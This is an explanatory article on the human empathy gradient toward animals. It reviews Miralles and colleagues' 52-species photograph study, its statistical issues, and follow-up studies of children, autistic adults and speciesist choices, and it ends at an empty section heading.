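# Human empathy toward animals and its decline with evolutionary distance

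## What empathy and evolutionary distance mean

People tend to report that they understand the feelings of apes and dogs better than those of fish or insects, and they more readily save apes and dogs. Several studies have found that these responses weaken as a species' evolutionary distance from humans grows. This decline is called the empathy gradient. Exceptions include pets, popular wild animals such as the tiger, and parasites.

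People can be asked whether they understand a fox's or a trout's feelings better, and which animal they would save if both were about to die. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, put questions of this kind to a large online sample, using photographs. Most people will probably choose the fox both times, but the first answer reports a sense of understanding and the second a wish to protect. Neither answer shows whether they think a trout can feel anything. Studies of the subject often fail to distinguish between understanding an animal's feelings, wanting to protect it and believing that it can feel.

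Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that sympathy "beyond the confines of man" seemed to be among the latest moral acquisitions, and he described it spreading until it included every sentient being. Radick (2024), in *As Man Advances in Civilisation…*, places the remark within a ranking of human peoples, in which those whom Darwin called savages apparently felt no such sympathy except toward their pets.

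### Empathy, compassion and attributed sentience

Darwin wrote "sympathy" because English did not yet have the word "empathy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Edward Titchener introduced it in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". People have never fully agreed on its meaning, but broadly, empathy is understanding or sharing what another being feels.

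Understanding another's feelings and sharing them are separate abilities. A person who sees a dog cower and concludes that it is afraid shows cognitive empathy, while one who becomes a little afraid at the sight shows affective empathy. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, uses "empathy" only for sharing feelings and sets four conditions: the observer is in an emotional state, the state resembles the other's, it arose from observing or imagining the other's state, and the observer knows that the other is its source. If the observer doesn't know the source, the response is only emotional contagion, which young children and many animals show. Singer calls the ability to understand other minds "theory of mind". People with psychopathy have intact theory of mind but share others' feelings less, and Singer reports that, in general,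 strong empathizers are not necessarily good at understanding other minds.

Both kinds of empathy are hard to apply to a trout. Singer's definition requires two emotional states to be similar, and nobody can say with much confidence what state the trout is in. Cognitive empathy has the same problem, because a claim to understand an animal is only as reliable as the means of checking it. The main photograph studies measure only how well people feel they can understand an animal. Even between humans, that feeling is a poor guide to actual understanding, because people's ratings of their own skill at reading others are almost unrelated to how well they do on tests.

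Compassion, which psychologists also call empathic concern, is concern for another's suffering and a wish to help. It does not require a matching emotion, so a vet can want to calm a frightened dog without being frightened. Shared feeling can even hinder help because, as Singer notes, observers often want to withdraw when another's pain becomes their own burden.

Attributed sentience is the degree to which people believe that a being can feel, whether or not it can. A person can hold this belief about an animal without feeling empathy for it.

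Each of the three can occur without another. Hunting is the clearest case of empathy without compassion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* describes empathy as often a fairly neutral way of gathering data about another's experience, and a hunter can use that data. Rane Willerslev's ethnography *Soul Hunters* centres on how the Yukaghirs of northeastern Siberia imitate the animals they hunt. Miralles and colleagues suggest that a similar skill may have helped early hominids anticipate how wild mammals would react.

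The Yukaghirs believe their prey have an inner life, so their case separates empathy from compassion but not from belief in sentience. Empathy without that belief is easier to find with lifeless things. Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, recorded the brain activity of 15 adults who looked at pictures of human and robot hands, some in painful situations such as a knife cutting a finger. A late part of the brain's response was larger for the painful pictures, for both human and robot hands. This is at most a faint sort of empathy, since a knife cutting a finger may hold people's attention even when the finger is a robot's.

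The best example of compassion without empathy is the oak in the 2019 survey. People were much readier to spare it than their sense of understanding it would predict. This is odd if compassion strictly means concern for suffering, since that presupposes something that might suffer. Perhaps some respondents half believed that the oak could, but more likely answers to "which would you save?" also reflect respect for size and age. Certain Buddhist traditions are a clearer case. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects* notes that they encourage people to minimise harm to living things even when it is uncertain whether those things can suffer.

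Some people believe that an animal can feel pain but never consider its welfare. In *Attitudes of clients of Dutch pest controllers towards animal welfare*, van Gerwen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who oversee rodent control for farms, food companies, municipalities and other organisations. Of the 122 who answered the questions on welfare, 63.1% agreed that rats and mice can feel pain, and 47.5% said that they never considered the welfare of pest rats and mice. At least 13 people must have held both positions, because the two shares add up to more than 100%. On a scale from 1 to 10 for the importance of welfare, pest rodents received a median of 1.1, while other groups of animals received medians of 7.4 to 9.2. Those other groups included laboratory animals, many of which are also rats and mice. More than two thirds of the respondents worked in agriculture, and their views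 were harsher than those of the rest, so the proportions cannot be applied to the Dutch public. The survey also did not measure empathy.

### Evolutionary trees and divergence time

Biologists draw the history of life as a tree in which each fork stands for an ancestral population that split into two lines. They usually measure the evolutionary distance between two living species by their divergence time, which is how many millions of years ago the species' ancestors separated. On the tree, this is the age of the fork where the two species' lines meet. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. Mammals form a clade, primates form a smaller one inside it, and humans and chimpanzees belong to a smaller one still.

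According to the dates Miralles and colleagues used, the human line split from the chimpanzee line 6.7 million years ago. It split from the line of the lamprey, a jawless fish, 615 million years ago, from that of jellyfish and their relatives 824 million years ago, and from that of plants 1,496 million years ago.

All members of a clade that split from the human line have the same divergence time from humans. Snails, earthworms, beetles and ticks belong to one such clade, so they are equally distant from humans, however differently people feel about them. Humans also do not rank above other animals in the evolutionary tree. A trout is as far from a fox as from a human, because the fox and the human share a more recent ancestor with each other than either does with the trout.

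Researchers estimate the dates by comparing the genetic sequences of living species and converting the differences into time, using fossils to calibrate the conversion. Miralles and colleagues took their dates from TimeTree, an online database of such estimates. Its fifth edition, described in *TimeTree 5*, covers 137,306 species. Sudhir Kumar, who started the database with S. Blair Hedges, explains in *Enabling data-driven discoveries in evolutionary genetics and genomics* that published dates differ because researchers use different methods and interpret the fossil record differently. Molecular dates are often older than the fossils suggest. This uncertainty is tolerable for the empathy gradient because an error of 20 or 30 million years is small on a scale that runs to 1,500 million.

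### Relatedness is not resemblance

The coelacanth, a sea fish that scientists knew only from fossils until 1938, is more closely related to humans than to trout. But it has scales and fins and looks far more like a trout, so people sorting photographs of the three into two piles would put the two fish together.

A coelacanth shares a more recent common ancestor with a human than with a trout. Coelacanths are lobe-finned fishes, which form a single clade with the land vertebrates, including humans, while trout are ray-finned fishes. *Conserved localization of Pax6 and Pax7 transcripts in the brain* dates the split between that clade and the ray-finned fishes to about 450 million years ago. *Ancient Grandeur of the Vertebrate Neuropeptide Y System Shown by the Coelacanth* puts it at about 424 million years ago and suggests that the coelacanth's line may have split from that of the land vertebrates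 only a few tens of millions of years later.

*Giant lungfish genome elucidates the conquest of land by vertebrates* identifies lungfishes as the nearest living relatives of land vertebrates. Biologists once took the coelacanth for the "missing link" between fishes and land vertebrates, a view that Ferrante and Cavin (2025), in *A deep dive into the coelacanth phylogeny*, describe as now dismissed. The dates are less settled. The lungfish study puts the common ancestor of lungfishes and land vertebrates at around 420 million years ago. This conflicts with dating the coelacanth's split to some tens of millions of years after 424 million years ago, because the coelacanth should have branched off before the lungfish did. Such mismatches are normal between studies that use different data, and none of them makes the coelacanth a closer relative of the trout than of land vertebrates. The word "fish"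 describes a body plan and a way of life, and it could name a clade only if foxes and humans counted as fish.

People can't perceive divergence time. When they look at a photograph of an animal, they react to visible features such as eyes, limbs and fur. Divergence time can track their reactions only because close relatives have usually kept more of these features in common. Miralles and colleagues treat it as a rough approximation of the external traits a species shares with humans. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, likewise writes that in perception, evolutionary distance often stands in for similarity of body and behaviour. A strong correlation between empathy and divergence time is therefore what one would expect if people responded to appearance and knew nothing of ancestry. Pairs like the coelacanth and the trout help separate the effects of appearance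 and ancestry, because both look like fish but the coelacanth is more closely related to humans. If ancestry had an effect of its own, people should feel more empathy for the coelacanth.

### How researchers measure the responses

The fox-or-trout question is a forced choice. After many such pairings, researchers score each species from 0 to 1 by the share of its pairings in which people chose it. This is an empathy score if the question was about understanding and a compassion score if it was about saving a life. The method is quick and doesn't require people to rate their feelings numerically.

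The scores are purely relative. Each pairing has one winner and one loser, so the average across all pairings is 0.5 however much empathy people feel. If everyone's empathy for every animal doubled, the scores could stay the same. A low score for the trout means that people preferred other species, but they may still feel a good deal of empathy for trout. The question about which animal to save is also hard to interpret, as Miralles and colleagues acknowledge, because an answer can express either whose death would upset the person more or a considered view of which animal deserves to survive.

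Rating scales allow absolute answers and can separate belief in an animal's capacity to feel from concern for it. For *Animal Images Database* (2019), Possidónio, Graça and colleagues had 509 Portuguese participants each rate 12 of 120 animal pictures on seven-point scales. One scale measured how capable of feeling the rater thought the animal was, and another measured the rater's own feelings of care and protection. Raters placed 57% of the animals high on capacity to feel but only 44% high on care. With the other ratings held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in cuteness predicted a rise of 0.60 standard deviations in care, while the same rise in capacity to feel predicted a rise of 0.08. The analysis seems to have used one data point per rater, though, so it compares people who find animals cute with people who do not, and is weaker evidence about differences between cute and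 plain species. People also shade their ratings toward what sounds good, a weakness of all self-report that Ragusa points out.

Bodily responses are harder to distort than self-reports. Westbury and Neumann (2008) showed people films of humans and other animals in distress and recorded the activity of the frowning muscle and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweat. According to *Harnessing Virtual Reality to Influence Attitudes Toward Beef Consumption*, both measures were higher for species closer to humans, as were the viewers' ratings of their own empathy. *Facial expression in humans as a measure of empathy towards farm animals* also uses viewers' faces, on the theory that perceiving another's emotion activates a similar state in the observer. Ragusa cites brain-imaging studies in which regions that respond to other people's pain were more active when participants watched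 mammals suffer than when they watched reptiles or insects. Skin conductance measures arousal, which disgust or fear can cause as readily as sympathy. None of these signals shows whether the viewer thinks the animal is suffering or would help it.

Donations, petitions and tasks in which people divide money among species come closer to measuring behavior. Donating costs money, so it tests commitment better than clicking on a photograph does, but it is a poor measure of feeling. Someone may give to tigers because they are rare, or because a tiger was on the leaflet. In experiments that Ragusa reviews, participants often gave more to popular mammals, but their preferences shifted once they learned what less popular species do for an ecosystem. A donor who learns this can give money to protect beetles without feeling anything for them.

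## How the decline was measured across 52 species

Until 2019, studies comparing people's empathy for different species covered mostly mammals and, less often, other vertebrates. *Empathy-Related Ratings to Still Images of Human and Nonhuman Animal Groups* (2015), for example, introduced a set of pictures of humans, other primates, four-legged mammals, birds and reptiles in distressing situations, because earlier film clips had varied too much in quality and setting. Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal (2015) cite several studies in which people attributed more human mental states to animals that looked and behaved more like humans. Such work can show that people respond more strongly to a monkey than to a lizard, but not how they respond to a snail or a cactus, or whether the decline levels off at some evolutionary distance.

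### Species, questions and raters

Miralles and colleagues wanted to cover as much of the visible living world as they could, so they chose 52 species: 47 animals (including humans), four plants and a fungus. The non-human species belong to 24 clades, each of which split from the human line at a different time. Half of these clades are mammals. Eleven clades, mostly close relatives of humans with few living species, have only one species in the sample. The clade with the most sampled species has eight: a snail, a cuttlefish, a scallop, an earthworm, a beetle, a shrimp, a spider and a tick. Any two species from the same clade had evolved separately for at least 45 million years, so they could serve as fairly independent samples of how people react to organisms at that distance.

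The researchers left out domestic animals because people may have bred them to be appealing. Where they could, they also avoided species made famous by the media, and used a beluga whale instead of a bottlenose dolphin. All the photographs show adults, since young mammals tend to attract more empathy. Each species has four photographs of different individuals, 208 in all. The four humans are two women and two men of different ethnic appearance.

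The website randomly assigned each rater one of two questions, which the rater answered by clicking on one of two photographs. The empathy question asked whose feelings or emotions the rater felt more able to understand, and the compassion question asked which of the two the rater would save first if both were about to die. Raters received no information about the organisms beyond the photographs. Each rater judged 22 pairs, and no species appeared in more than one pair. The two species in a pair always came from different clades, so a beetle was never paired with a tick. At the end, the website repeated three of the pairs to check the rater's consistency.

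In November and December 2018, 3,509 people took part, and the researchers kept 2,347 of them, 1,134 for empathy and 1,213 for compassion. They excluded minors, people with incomplete data, people who contradicted themselves on more than one of the three repeated pairs, and everyone without a European nationality. The last exclusion was meant to reduce cultural differences, but it limits the results to Europeans. Miralles and colleagues call for studies of hunter-gatherers and pastoral peoples before anyone extends the pattern to all humans. About 61% of the raters were women, and all were volunteers who knew the survey was about how people perceive other organisms. They probably cared about animals somewhat more than most people do.

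Each species appeared about 960 times in the empathy test, so chance differences in which raters saw it are unlikely to have shifted its score by more than about 0.03.

### The model and its units

Miralles and colleagues analysed the individual choices with a mixed logistic regression. A logistic regression estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with some other quantity. The outcome in this case is whether the rater picks the left-hand species, and the quantity is the difference between the two species' divergence times. The regression is "mixed" because it also allows each species and each rater a deviation of their own, so that one unusually popular animal doesn't distort the general estimate. In simplified form, the model is:

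ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + (b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …) × D + s + r

In the equation, p is the probability that the rater picks the left-hand species, and D is how much further from humans the right-hand species is. The coefficient b measures how strongly this difference affects the choice. Each x is a trait of the rater, such as age or diet, and its coefficient c measures how much the trait strengthens or weakens the effect of distance. The terms s and r are the deviations of the species and the rater, and a is a constant. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, measured in logits. Zero logits means an even chance, one logit a probability of 73%, and three logits 95%.

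The paper gives b as 2.54 logits per million years for empathy and 0.63 for compassion. These values can't be right as stated. Suppose a chimpanzee is on the left, a lamprey is on the right, and every term except b × D is zero. The two species diverged from humans 6.7 and 615 million years ago, so D is 608.3. For empathy, b × D is then 1,545 logits, which means no rater would ever choose the lamprey.

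The problem is just as bad with close relatives. For a human and a chimpanzee, D is 6.7 and the product is 17 logits, or odds of about 25 million to one in favour of the human. Miralles, Grandgeorge and Raymond (2022), who reused the 2019 answers in *Self-perceived empathic abilities of people with autism towards living beings*, reported that raters chose the human in only 69.4% of pairings with another primate.

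The researchers most likely rescaled D before fitting the model and then described the coefficient as if they hadn't. If the true unit is a billion years, the chimpanzee gets 1.55 logits and an 82% chance of being chosen over the lamprey, which is believable. But the main text mentions no rescaling, and another number in it seems to be in a different unit. The slopes fitted to the species' scores, −0.0012 per million years for empathy and −0.00078 for compassion, differ by 0.00042. The paper gives the difference as 0.156, about 370 times as much.

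That would fit a unit of roughly 370 million years, which could be the standard deviation of the species' divergence times. Statisticians often divide a variable by its standard deviation before fitting this kind of model. If the same unit applied to b, the chimpanzee would beat the lamprey 98% of the time. The chimpanzee won 86% of its pairings overall and presumably did better than that against a lamprey, so the shorter unit may be closer to the truth, but this is a guess. The 2022 paper and *Influence of phylogenetic proximity on children's empathy towards other species* (Dollion, Miralles and colleagues, 2025), which tested other groups of raters, also give their coefficients per million years.

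The mistake doesn't affect the finding that distance matters. Rescaling multiplies an estimate and its standard error by the same factor, so the estimates for empathy and compassion are about 13 and 5 standard errors from zero in any unit. But it would be unwise to quote 2.54 as a measure of how fast empathy declines.

### The scores

Species-level scores avoid the problem because they are simple proportions and don't depend on the regression. Miralles and colleagues fitted a curve to the 52 scores for each question. The empathy curve is a constant minus 0.0012T plus 0.00000053T², where T is the divergence time in millions of years. The compassion curve has the same form, with coefficients of 0.00078 and 0.00000039. The squared term makes both curves fall steeply at first and then flatten as T increases.

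| | Empathy | Compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest score | 0.12 and 0.91 | 0.08 and 0.79 |
| Fitted fall from 0 to 100 million years | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Fitted fall from 500 to 600 million years | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Estimated start of the flat stretch, in millions of years | 611 | 565 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 518 to 703 | 413 to 797 |

The lowest empathy score went to rockweed, a seaweed, and the highest to the orangutan. Humans came fourth with 0.87, behind the orangutan and narrowly behind the gorilla. The chimpanzee, the closest relative of humans, scored 0.86. Humans scored reliably lower than the orangutan, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that resemblance to humans produces empathy. In 2022, Miralles and colleagues calculated that the difference would become statistically insignificant if only 12 raters who had preferred another species to the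 human were removed, so a few people who always click on the animal could well account for it. They also suggested that the four human portraits might have been responsible.

Across the 52 species, empathy and compassion scores had a correlation of 0.868, so the species whose feelings some raters thought they understood were mostly the ones other raters would save. Each rater answered only one of the two questions, so the correlation can't come from raters keeping their answers consistent, but it also doesn't show that the people who feel they understand an animal are the ones who would rescue it.

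Compassion followed divergence time less closely than empathy did. The tick, the oak and the great white shark were the most striking exceptions. A milder exception, noted in a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, is that raters were more willing to save the platypus than the lizard or the alligator, although its empathy score was similar to theirs.

Raters also answered faster when the two species differed more in how long ago they diverged from humans. Each additional 100 million years of difference cut response time by 0.168 seconds, so raters took about a second less to choose between a chimpanzee and a lamprey than between two equally distant species. Compassion choices took 1.43 seconds longer than empathy choices at every distance, and several raters wrote to the researchers that they found the compassion choices uncomfortable. The results section reverses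 the two averages, giving 7.96 seconds for empathy and 6.54 for compassion. This is probably a mistake, because the discussion treats compassion as the slower task and the 2022 paper gives 6.61 seconds for the empathy question.

Some kinds of rater favoured close relatives more strongly than others did. Age, knowledge of biodiversity, and opinions on hunting, fishing and the value of animal life altered the effect of distance on both empathy and compassion. Sex detectably altered it only for empathy, and diet and the number of kinds of pet a person owned only for compassion. The result for diet makes sense because vegetarians have usually thought about which animals people ought to spare, but don't necessarily feel they understand a cuttlefish any better than meat-eaters do. None of these traits made the decline disappear.

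### Where the decline levels off

To find where the scores stop falling, Miralles and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend and estimated the bend's position from the data. For empathy, the bend was at a divergence time from humans of 611 million years. This is almost exactly at the boundary between jawed vertebrates and the lamprey, but the confidence interval is nearly 200 million years wide.

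The researchers prefer a different boundary, 824 million years ago, when jellyfish and their relatives split off, and empathy should reach its minimum there. Most animals with a left and a right side also have a head, a back and a belly, and they move about. Jellyfish, fungi and plants lack these features, so people see almost nothing in them that corresponds to a human body.

That date lies outside the confidence intervals for both questions. Miralles and colleagues attribute the mismatch to sea urchins, tunicates (small sac-like sea animals) and scallops. All three descend from two-sided ancestors, but a head or front is hard to make out on them, and raters scored them as low as jellyfish and plants. Those low scores would have moved the estimated bend toward the present. The explanation is reasonable, and it implies that body plan matters more than ancestry. But the researchers proposed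 it after seeing the data, and it is hard to check with so few species of this kind.

The flat stretch may also come from the task itself, because raters had to choose one of the two photographs even if they felt they understood neither organism. About 20 of the 52 species belong to clades that split off at least 615 million years ago. If raters felt no understanding of these 20 and some understanding of the other 32, each of the 20 would lose to all of the 32 and win about half its pairings with the other 19. Each would then score about 9.5 out of 51, or 0.19, regardless of its divergence time, and the curve would be flat across these species.

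One would therefore expect a low, flat stretch of scores if people felt no empathy for those species. Miralles and colleagues instead interpret the stretch as a minimal response that may come from recognising something as alive. The scores can't distinguish between the two interpretations, but letting participants answer "neither" would have helped.

### Relative scores and felt understanding

A species' score depends on which species it is paired with, as well as on how people feel about it. In the 2022 paper, 202 autistic adults took the empathy test, and humans scored 0.53 across all 52 species. In the 2025 paper, Dollion and colleagues reanalysed the same answers but counted only the pairings among 35 chordates, the group made up of vertebrates and a few relatives such as tunicates. The human score fell to 0.42 because the reanalysis left out the pairings in which people had most often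 chosen the human.

The 2019 scores also depend on the choice of species, which included many mammals but only one insect, a beetle. More insects would probably have raised every mammal's score. Changing the mix of species would be unlikely to alter their order much, but it could alter the exact scores and the slopes.

Forced choices also don't show how strong a preference is. Someone who would sacrifice a thousand snails for one fox and someone who only slightly prefers the fox can click on the same photograph. The forum commentary notes that people's compassion for different animals might vary by several orders of magnitude, and that a study could estimate this by asking how many animals of one species are worth one of another.

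The commentary also argues that four photographs may be too few to represent a species. The regression accounted for differences among species and among raters but not among photographs, so one appealing photograph could raise a species' score undetected. Across 52 species, this is more likely to add noise than to create a trend. It would matter more if appealing photographs were easier to find for close relatives of humans, which may well be the case on the internet.

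The empathy question is useful because it covers only one thing. Piazza, a psychologist at Lancaster University, says that measures of empathy toward animals often combine understanding what an animal might be feeling with sharing the feeling. However, the 2019 question measures only how well people believe they understand an animal's feelings. Dollion and colleagues, whose version of the test has the same limit, recommend measuring how accurately people read the emotions of different species.

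People may overrate how well they understand animals in particular. As Miralles and colleagues argued in 2022, people can learn from conversation that they have badly misread someone, but an animal seldom corrects the mistake except by biting or running away. A rater who has misread the faces of zoo apes for thirty years may therefore feel sure of understanding them. The empathy scores could thus decline smoothly with distance even if people read an orangutan's moods hardly any better than a tortoise's.

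### Whether the decline has breaks

Miralles and colleagues saw no break in the empathy scores at the sharp moral lines people often draw between organisms. The Abrahamic religions separate humans from all other organisms, vegetarians who eat fish separate fish from land vertebrates, vegans separate animals from plants, and many animal welfare laws separate vertebrates from invertebrates. The researchers conclude that people perceive a gradual change in how many features an organism shares with humans, and that the sharp lines come from ethical values.

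The data only weakly support the conclusion that the decline has no sudden drop. The researchers fitted a smooth curve and a bent line, neither of which can include one. A proper test would add a drop at a boundary, such as the one between vertebrates and invertebrates, and check whether the curve then fits the scores better. Even that test would have limited power, because forced choices tend to smooth out large gaps. If all raters ranked the 52 species in the same order, the scores would fall from 1 to 0 in equal steps of about 0.02, even if people felt a hundred times as much for the lowest-ranked vertebrate as for the highest-ranked invertebrate.

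Raters disagree, and how much they disagree about a pair of species gives some information about the size of the gap between them. If nearly everyone chose the barracuda over the snail but opinion was split between the snail and the earthworm, there would probably be a break between the barracuda and the snail. Comparing pairs of species on either side of a boundary would therefore be more informative than looking at the overall curve.

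The boundary between vertebrates and invertebrates is the most doubtful case. It falls between the lamprey, at 615 million years, and the tunicates, at 676 million, which is within the confidence interval for the bend in the empathy curve. Miralles and colleagues are not contradicting themselves, because a bend is a change in slope rather than a sudden drop. But the curve falls steadily among vertebrates and then goes flat, so people distinguish much more among vertebrates than among invertebrates. A law that protects vertebrates and ignores most other animals is fairly close to this pattern.

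The scores could hardly show a break between animals and plants even if there was one, because jellyfish and cacti are both on the flat stretch, where raters may no longer have had any feelings to rank. Most people would presumably say they understand neither, which tells us little about whether they see a difference in kind between the two.

Empathy may drop slightly more between humans and other animals than evolutionary distance predicts. Only 6.7 million years separate humans from chimpanzees, so the model predicts a nearly even split between them in either of the plausible units. Yet raters chose the human in more than two thirds of pairings with other primates. Distance explains part of this, because some of those primates were more distant than the chimpanzee and the curve is steepest near zero. It probably doesn't explain all of it, and most raters seem to have favored humans somewhat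 for being human. This preference isn't visible in the overall human score if, as seems likely, a minority of raters always chose the animal.

Miralles and colleagues' conclusions about fish are better supported. Scores decline through the vertebrates with no obvious gap between fish and land animals, and the test distinguishes best between species in this part of the range.

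## How the decline differs in children and autistic adults

Miralles and colleagues surveyed only adults in 2019, who have had decades to learn which animals other people care about. If people learn the empathy gradient, it should be weak in young children and grow with age. The decline should be about as steep at six as at forty if resemblance to humans is enough to produce it, because a lamprey looks no more human to a child than to an adult. Many autistic adults find other people hard to read, so their answers can show whether the gradient depends on that ability.

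### French children

Dollion and colleagues tested 308 children aged 5 to 12 in French schools and community centres, one at a time in a quiet room. Each child judged 18 pairs of photographs from the 2019 set. The researchers kept only the 35 chordates so that they could collect more answers per species. The chordates most distant from humans were two tunicates.

The children had more help than the adults. They first watched short films of three dogs reuniting with their owners, one playful, one avoidant and one indifferent, and said what they thought each dog felt. The experimenter explained that "understanding" an animal's feelings meant guessing them correctly. The experimenter also named both species in every pair, whereas the adults saw only the photographs. Both differences probably favoured close relatives of humans, because the films used a mammal as the example of an animal with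 readable feelings, and a child is more likely to know the word "fox" than the name of a tunicate.

The children's scores fell with evolutionary distance, from 0.76 to 0.08, and were highest for humans. The coefficient for distance was 1.17, less than half the adults' 2.54, but those two numbers come from different sets of species, and their units are doubtful. When Dollion and colleagues put both groups into one model, using only the adults' answers about the same 35 species, the decline was still clearly steeper in adults. The difference between children and adults was largest for pairs that included a non-human primate.

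The films and the spoken names are unlikely to explain the children's weaker decline, since they should have made the decline steeper. Recruitment may explain some of it. The adults had volunteered for a survey about living things, while the children came through their schools, and knowledge of biodiversity alters the effect of evolutionary distance. But this difference in recruitment doesn't apply when the children are compared with each other, and the decline was still steeper in older children.

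Younger children may also have guessed more. A child who would normally pick the closer relative 90% of the time, but guesses on half the pairs, will pick it only 70% of the time. The researchers removed 30 children who contradicted themselves on more than one of three repeated pairs. A child who guesses throughout has a 50% chance of passing that check, so perhaps another 30 guessers remained, about a tenth of the sample. They would weaken the decline a little, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference from adults. If guessing explains the age effect, younger children should have contradicted themselves more often on the repeated pairs, which could be checked in the existing data.

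Two thirds of the children had pets, which made no detectable difference to their choices. Neither did living in the countryside or activities such as horse riding. However, most of the pets were cats and dogs, and the photographs showed no domestic animals. The researchers also didn't ask about pets the family no longer had.

The children's empathy for other children, which they rated on a 20-item questionnaire, had no detectable link to the strength of the decline either. Dollion and colleagues point out that the questionnaire covers sharing feelings as well as understanding them, while the photograph test covers only understanding. The scoring is another likely reason, because a child who feels more for every creature, human or not, will still rank the species in the same order. According to the paper's summary, children with animals at home tended to have more empathy for their peers,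 but they averaged 18.8 against 17.9 for children without, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### Autistic adults

Many studies report weaker empathy in autistic people, but they measured it with questionnaires that are almost entirely about other humans. In 2022, Miralles and colleagues therefore gave the original empathy test, with all 52 species, to autistic adults from French-speaking European countries. They recruited participants through French autism centres, associations and social networks, and kept the 202 who reported a professional diagnosis. About two thirds reported Asperger's syndrome, a former diagnosis for autistic people without marked language or intellectual delay. The results may not hold for autistic people who need more support.

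The comparison group was the 1,134 adults who had answered the same question in 2019. The two groups' average scores for each clade, excluding humans, had a correlation of 0.99. The autistic group's scores were slightly closer together, so its decline was a little weaker. All the large differences between the groups involved humans.

| | Autistic adults | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Human score | 0.53 | 0.87 |
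| Rank of humans among the 52 species | 22nd | 4th |
| Human chosen over another primate | 21.7% | 69.4% |
| Human chosen over another mammal | 28.3% | 76.2% |
| Highest-scoring species | Fox, 0.84 | Orangutan, 0.91 |

In the autistic group, humans scored about as high as amphibians (0.51) and reptiles (0.57), and lower than birds (0.65). Other great apes scored 0.86.

The ape scores are the main reason to think that reading humans and reading animals are partly separate abilities. Apes have faces, hands and postures much like those of people. If autism made it hard to read such features in general, scores for apes should have dropped along with those for humans, but they barely did.

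Because the scores are relative, the test can't show that autistic adults understand animals as well as other people do. But an equal loss of confidence across all species could not have moved humans from 4th place to 22nd.

When Dollion and colleagues kept only chordates, the human score among autistic raters fell to 0.42. This implies that the raters had chosen the human in roughly 70% of the omitted pairings. In the other 30% or so, they felt they understood an invertebrate, a plant or a fungus better than a person.

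Miralles and colleagues suggest several reasons for autistic adults' low score for humans. People cry from joy, laugh from nerves and hide their feelings out of politeness, so an observer needs to know the context. Animals' expressions are probably more direct. Many autistic people also find eye contact with humans unpleasant. They may also have found out more often than others that they had misread someone, and so learned to doubt their judgement of people in particular. If so, the difference between the groups partly reflects how much each trusts its own judgement, and the comparison group may be overconfident about humans.

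Even the comparison group ranked the orangutan above humans. Miralles and colleagues suggest that people in general may have a mild form of the same difficulty with human emotions, and that a few undiagnosed or undeclared autistic raters may have lowered the human score. Autistic people are usually estimated to make up 0.5 to 2% of the population, so a group of 1,134 would include between 6 and 23. That could be enough to explain the orangutan's reliable lead, since removing 12 raters would make it unreliable. But the researchers would have to remove at least 49 raters before humans scored reliably higher than the chimpanzee, so autism can't be the whole explanation. The choice of human portraits doesn't obviously explain the result either, because the French children saw the same four portraits and ranked humans first.

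### Choosing between human and animal lives

Even if children feel they understand humans best, they may not put human lives first. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks and Caviola (2021) asked American children aged 5 to 9 which of two sinking boats they would save. When one boat held a person and the other a dog, 35% of the 207 children chose the person, 28% chose the dog and the rest couldn't decide. Of 222 adults, 85% chose the person. Children favoured people more clearly over pigs, with 57% choosing the person and 18% the pig.

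When the second boat held 100 dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs, while 61% of the adults saved the one person. (The claim in the paper's summary that almost all adults did so overstates the result for dogs.) The pattern remained after the researchers excluded children who had, for example, saved ten plates over a person, so a preference for the larger number doesn't explain it. A smaller group of children said what a character who always does the right thing would do, and they too gave humans much less priority than adults did. Their answers therefore seem to reflect moral judgement as well as a fondness for dogs.

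Children and adults in the main study had similar beliefs about how intelligent and sentient humans, dogs and pigs are, so those beliefs can't explain why they chose differently. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, tested this more directly in the United States and Spain. They told participants about a magical snowfall that had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so, while all could feel pain and emotion equally. In both countries, adults still tended to save a clever person over an equally clever monkey, but children aged 6 to 10 did so much less.

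The researchers conclude that children are less speciesist than adults, meaning that they give less weight to species membership itself. They also concede that children may tend to treat any two options equally. The American results support this concern, because the children were also evenly split between a clever and a less clever person. But the Spanish children favoured the cleverer person about as strongly as Spanish adults did.

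These studies compare humans only with other mammals, so they don't test whether children would save a fish over an insect. Even among mammals, the choices don't always follow evolutionary distance. Paruzel-Czachura (2024) used toy figures to ask Polish children which track a runaway train should take. Of 170 children, 58% saved one person over one dog and 72% saved one person over one chimpanzee. For adults, the figures were 83% and 89%. Both groups therefore gave the dog more weight than the chimpanzee, although chimpanzees are much more closely related to humans. Unlike the adults, the children also rated dogs as more intelligent than chimpanzees.

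The preference for humans probably strengthens most in adolescence. Wilks and Caviola found no reliable change between ages 5 and 9. In *The Development of Speciesism*, McGuire, Palmer and Faber found that children aged 9 to 11 were less speciesist than adults aged 18 to 21 or 29 to 59.

Some change may begin earlier. Karri Neldner and colleagues asked children to place people, animals and other things nearer to or further from the centre of their concern. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports that children of about four put more animals and fewer people at the centre than ten-year-olds did. Wilks and Caviola describe the same research as showing that children care about a wider range of beings as they grow older. Both can be true if older children care at least a little about more kinds of being but reserve the centre for humans.

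Wilks and Caviola suspect that adolescents absorb the view that humans are morally special as they learn how society uses animals for food and experiments. Marshall and colleagues add that older children better understand that helping one being can mean not helping another. Neither explanation has much to do with reading an animal's face. The growing preference for human lives and the steepening empathy gradient may therefore be separate developments, even though adults distinguish between species more sharply than children do in both. Asking children which of the 35 species they would save would show whether the two develop together.

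### What might make the decline steeper with age

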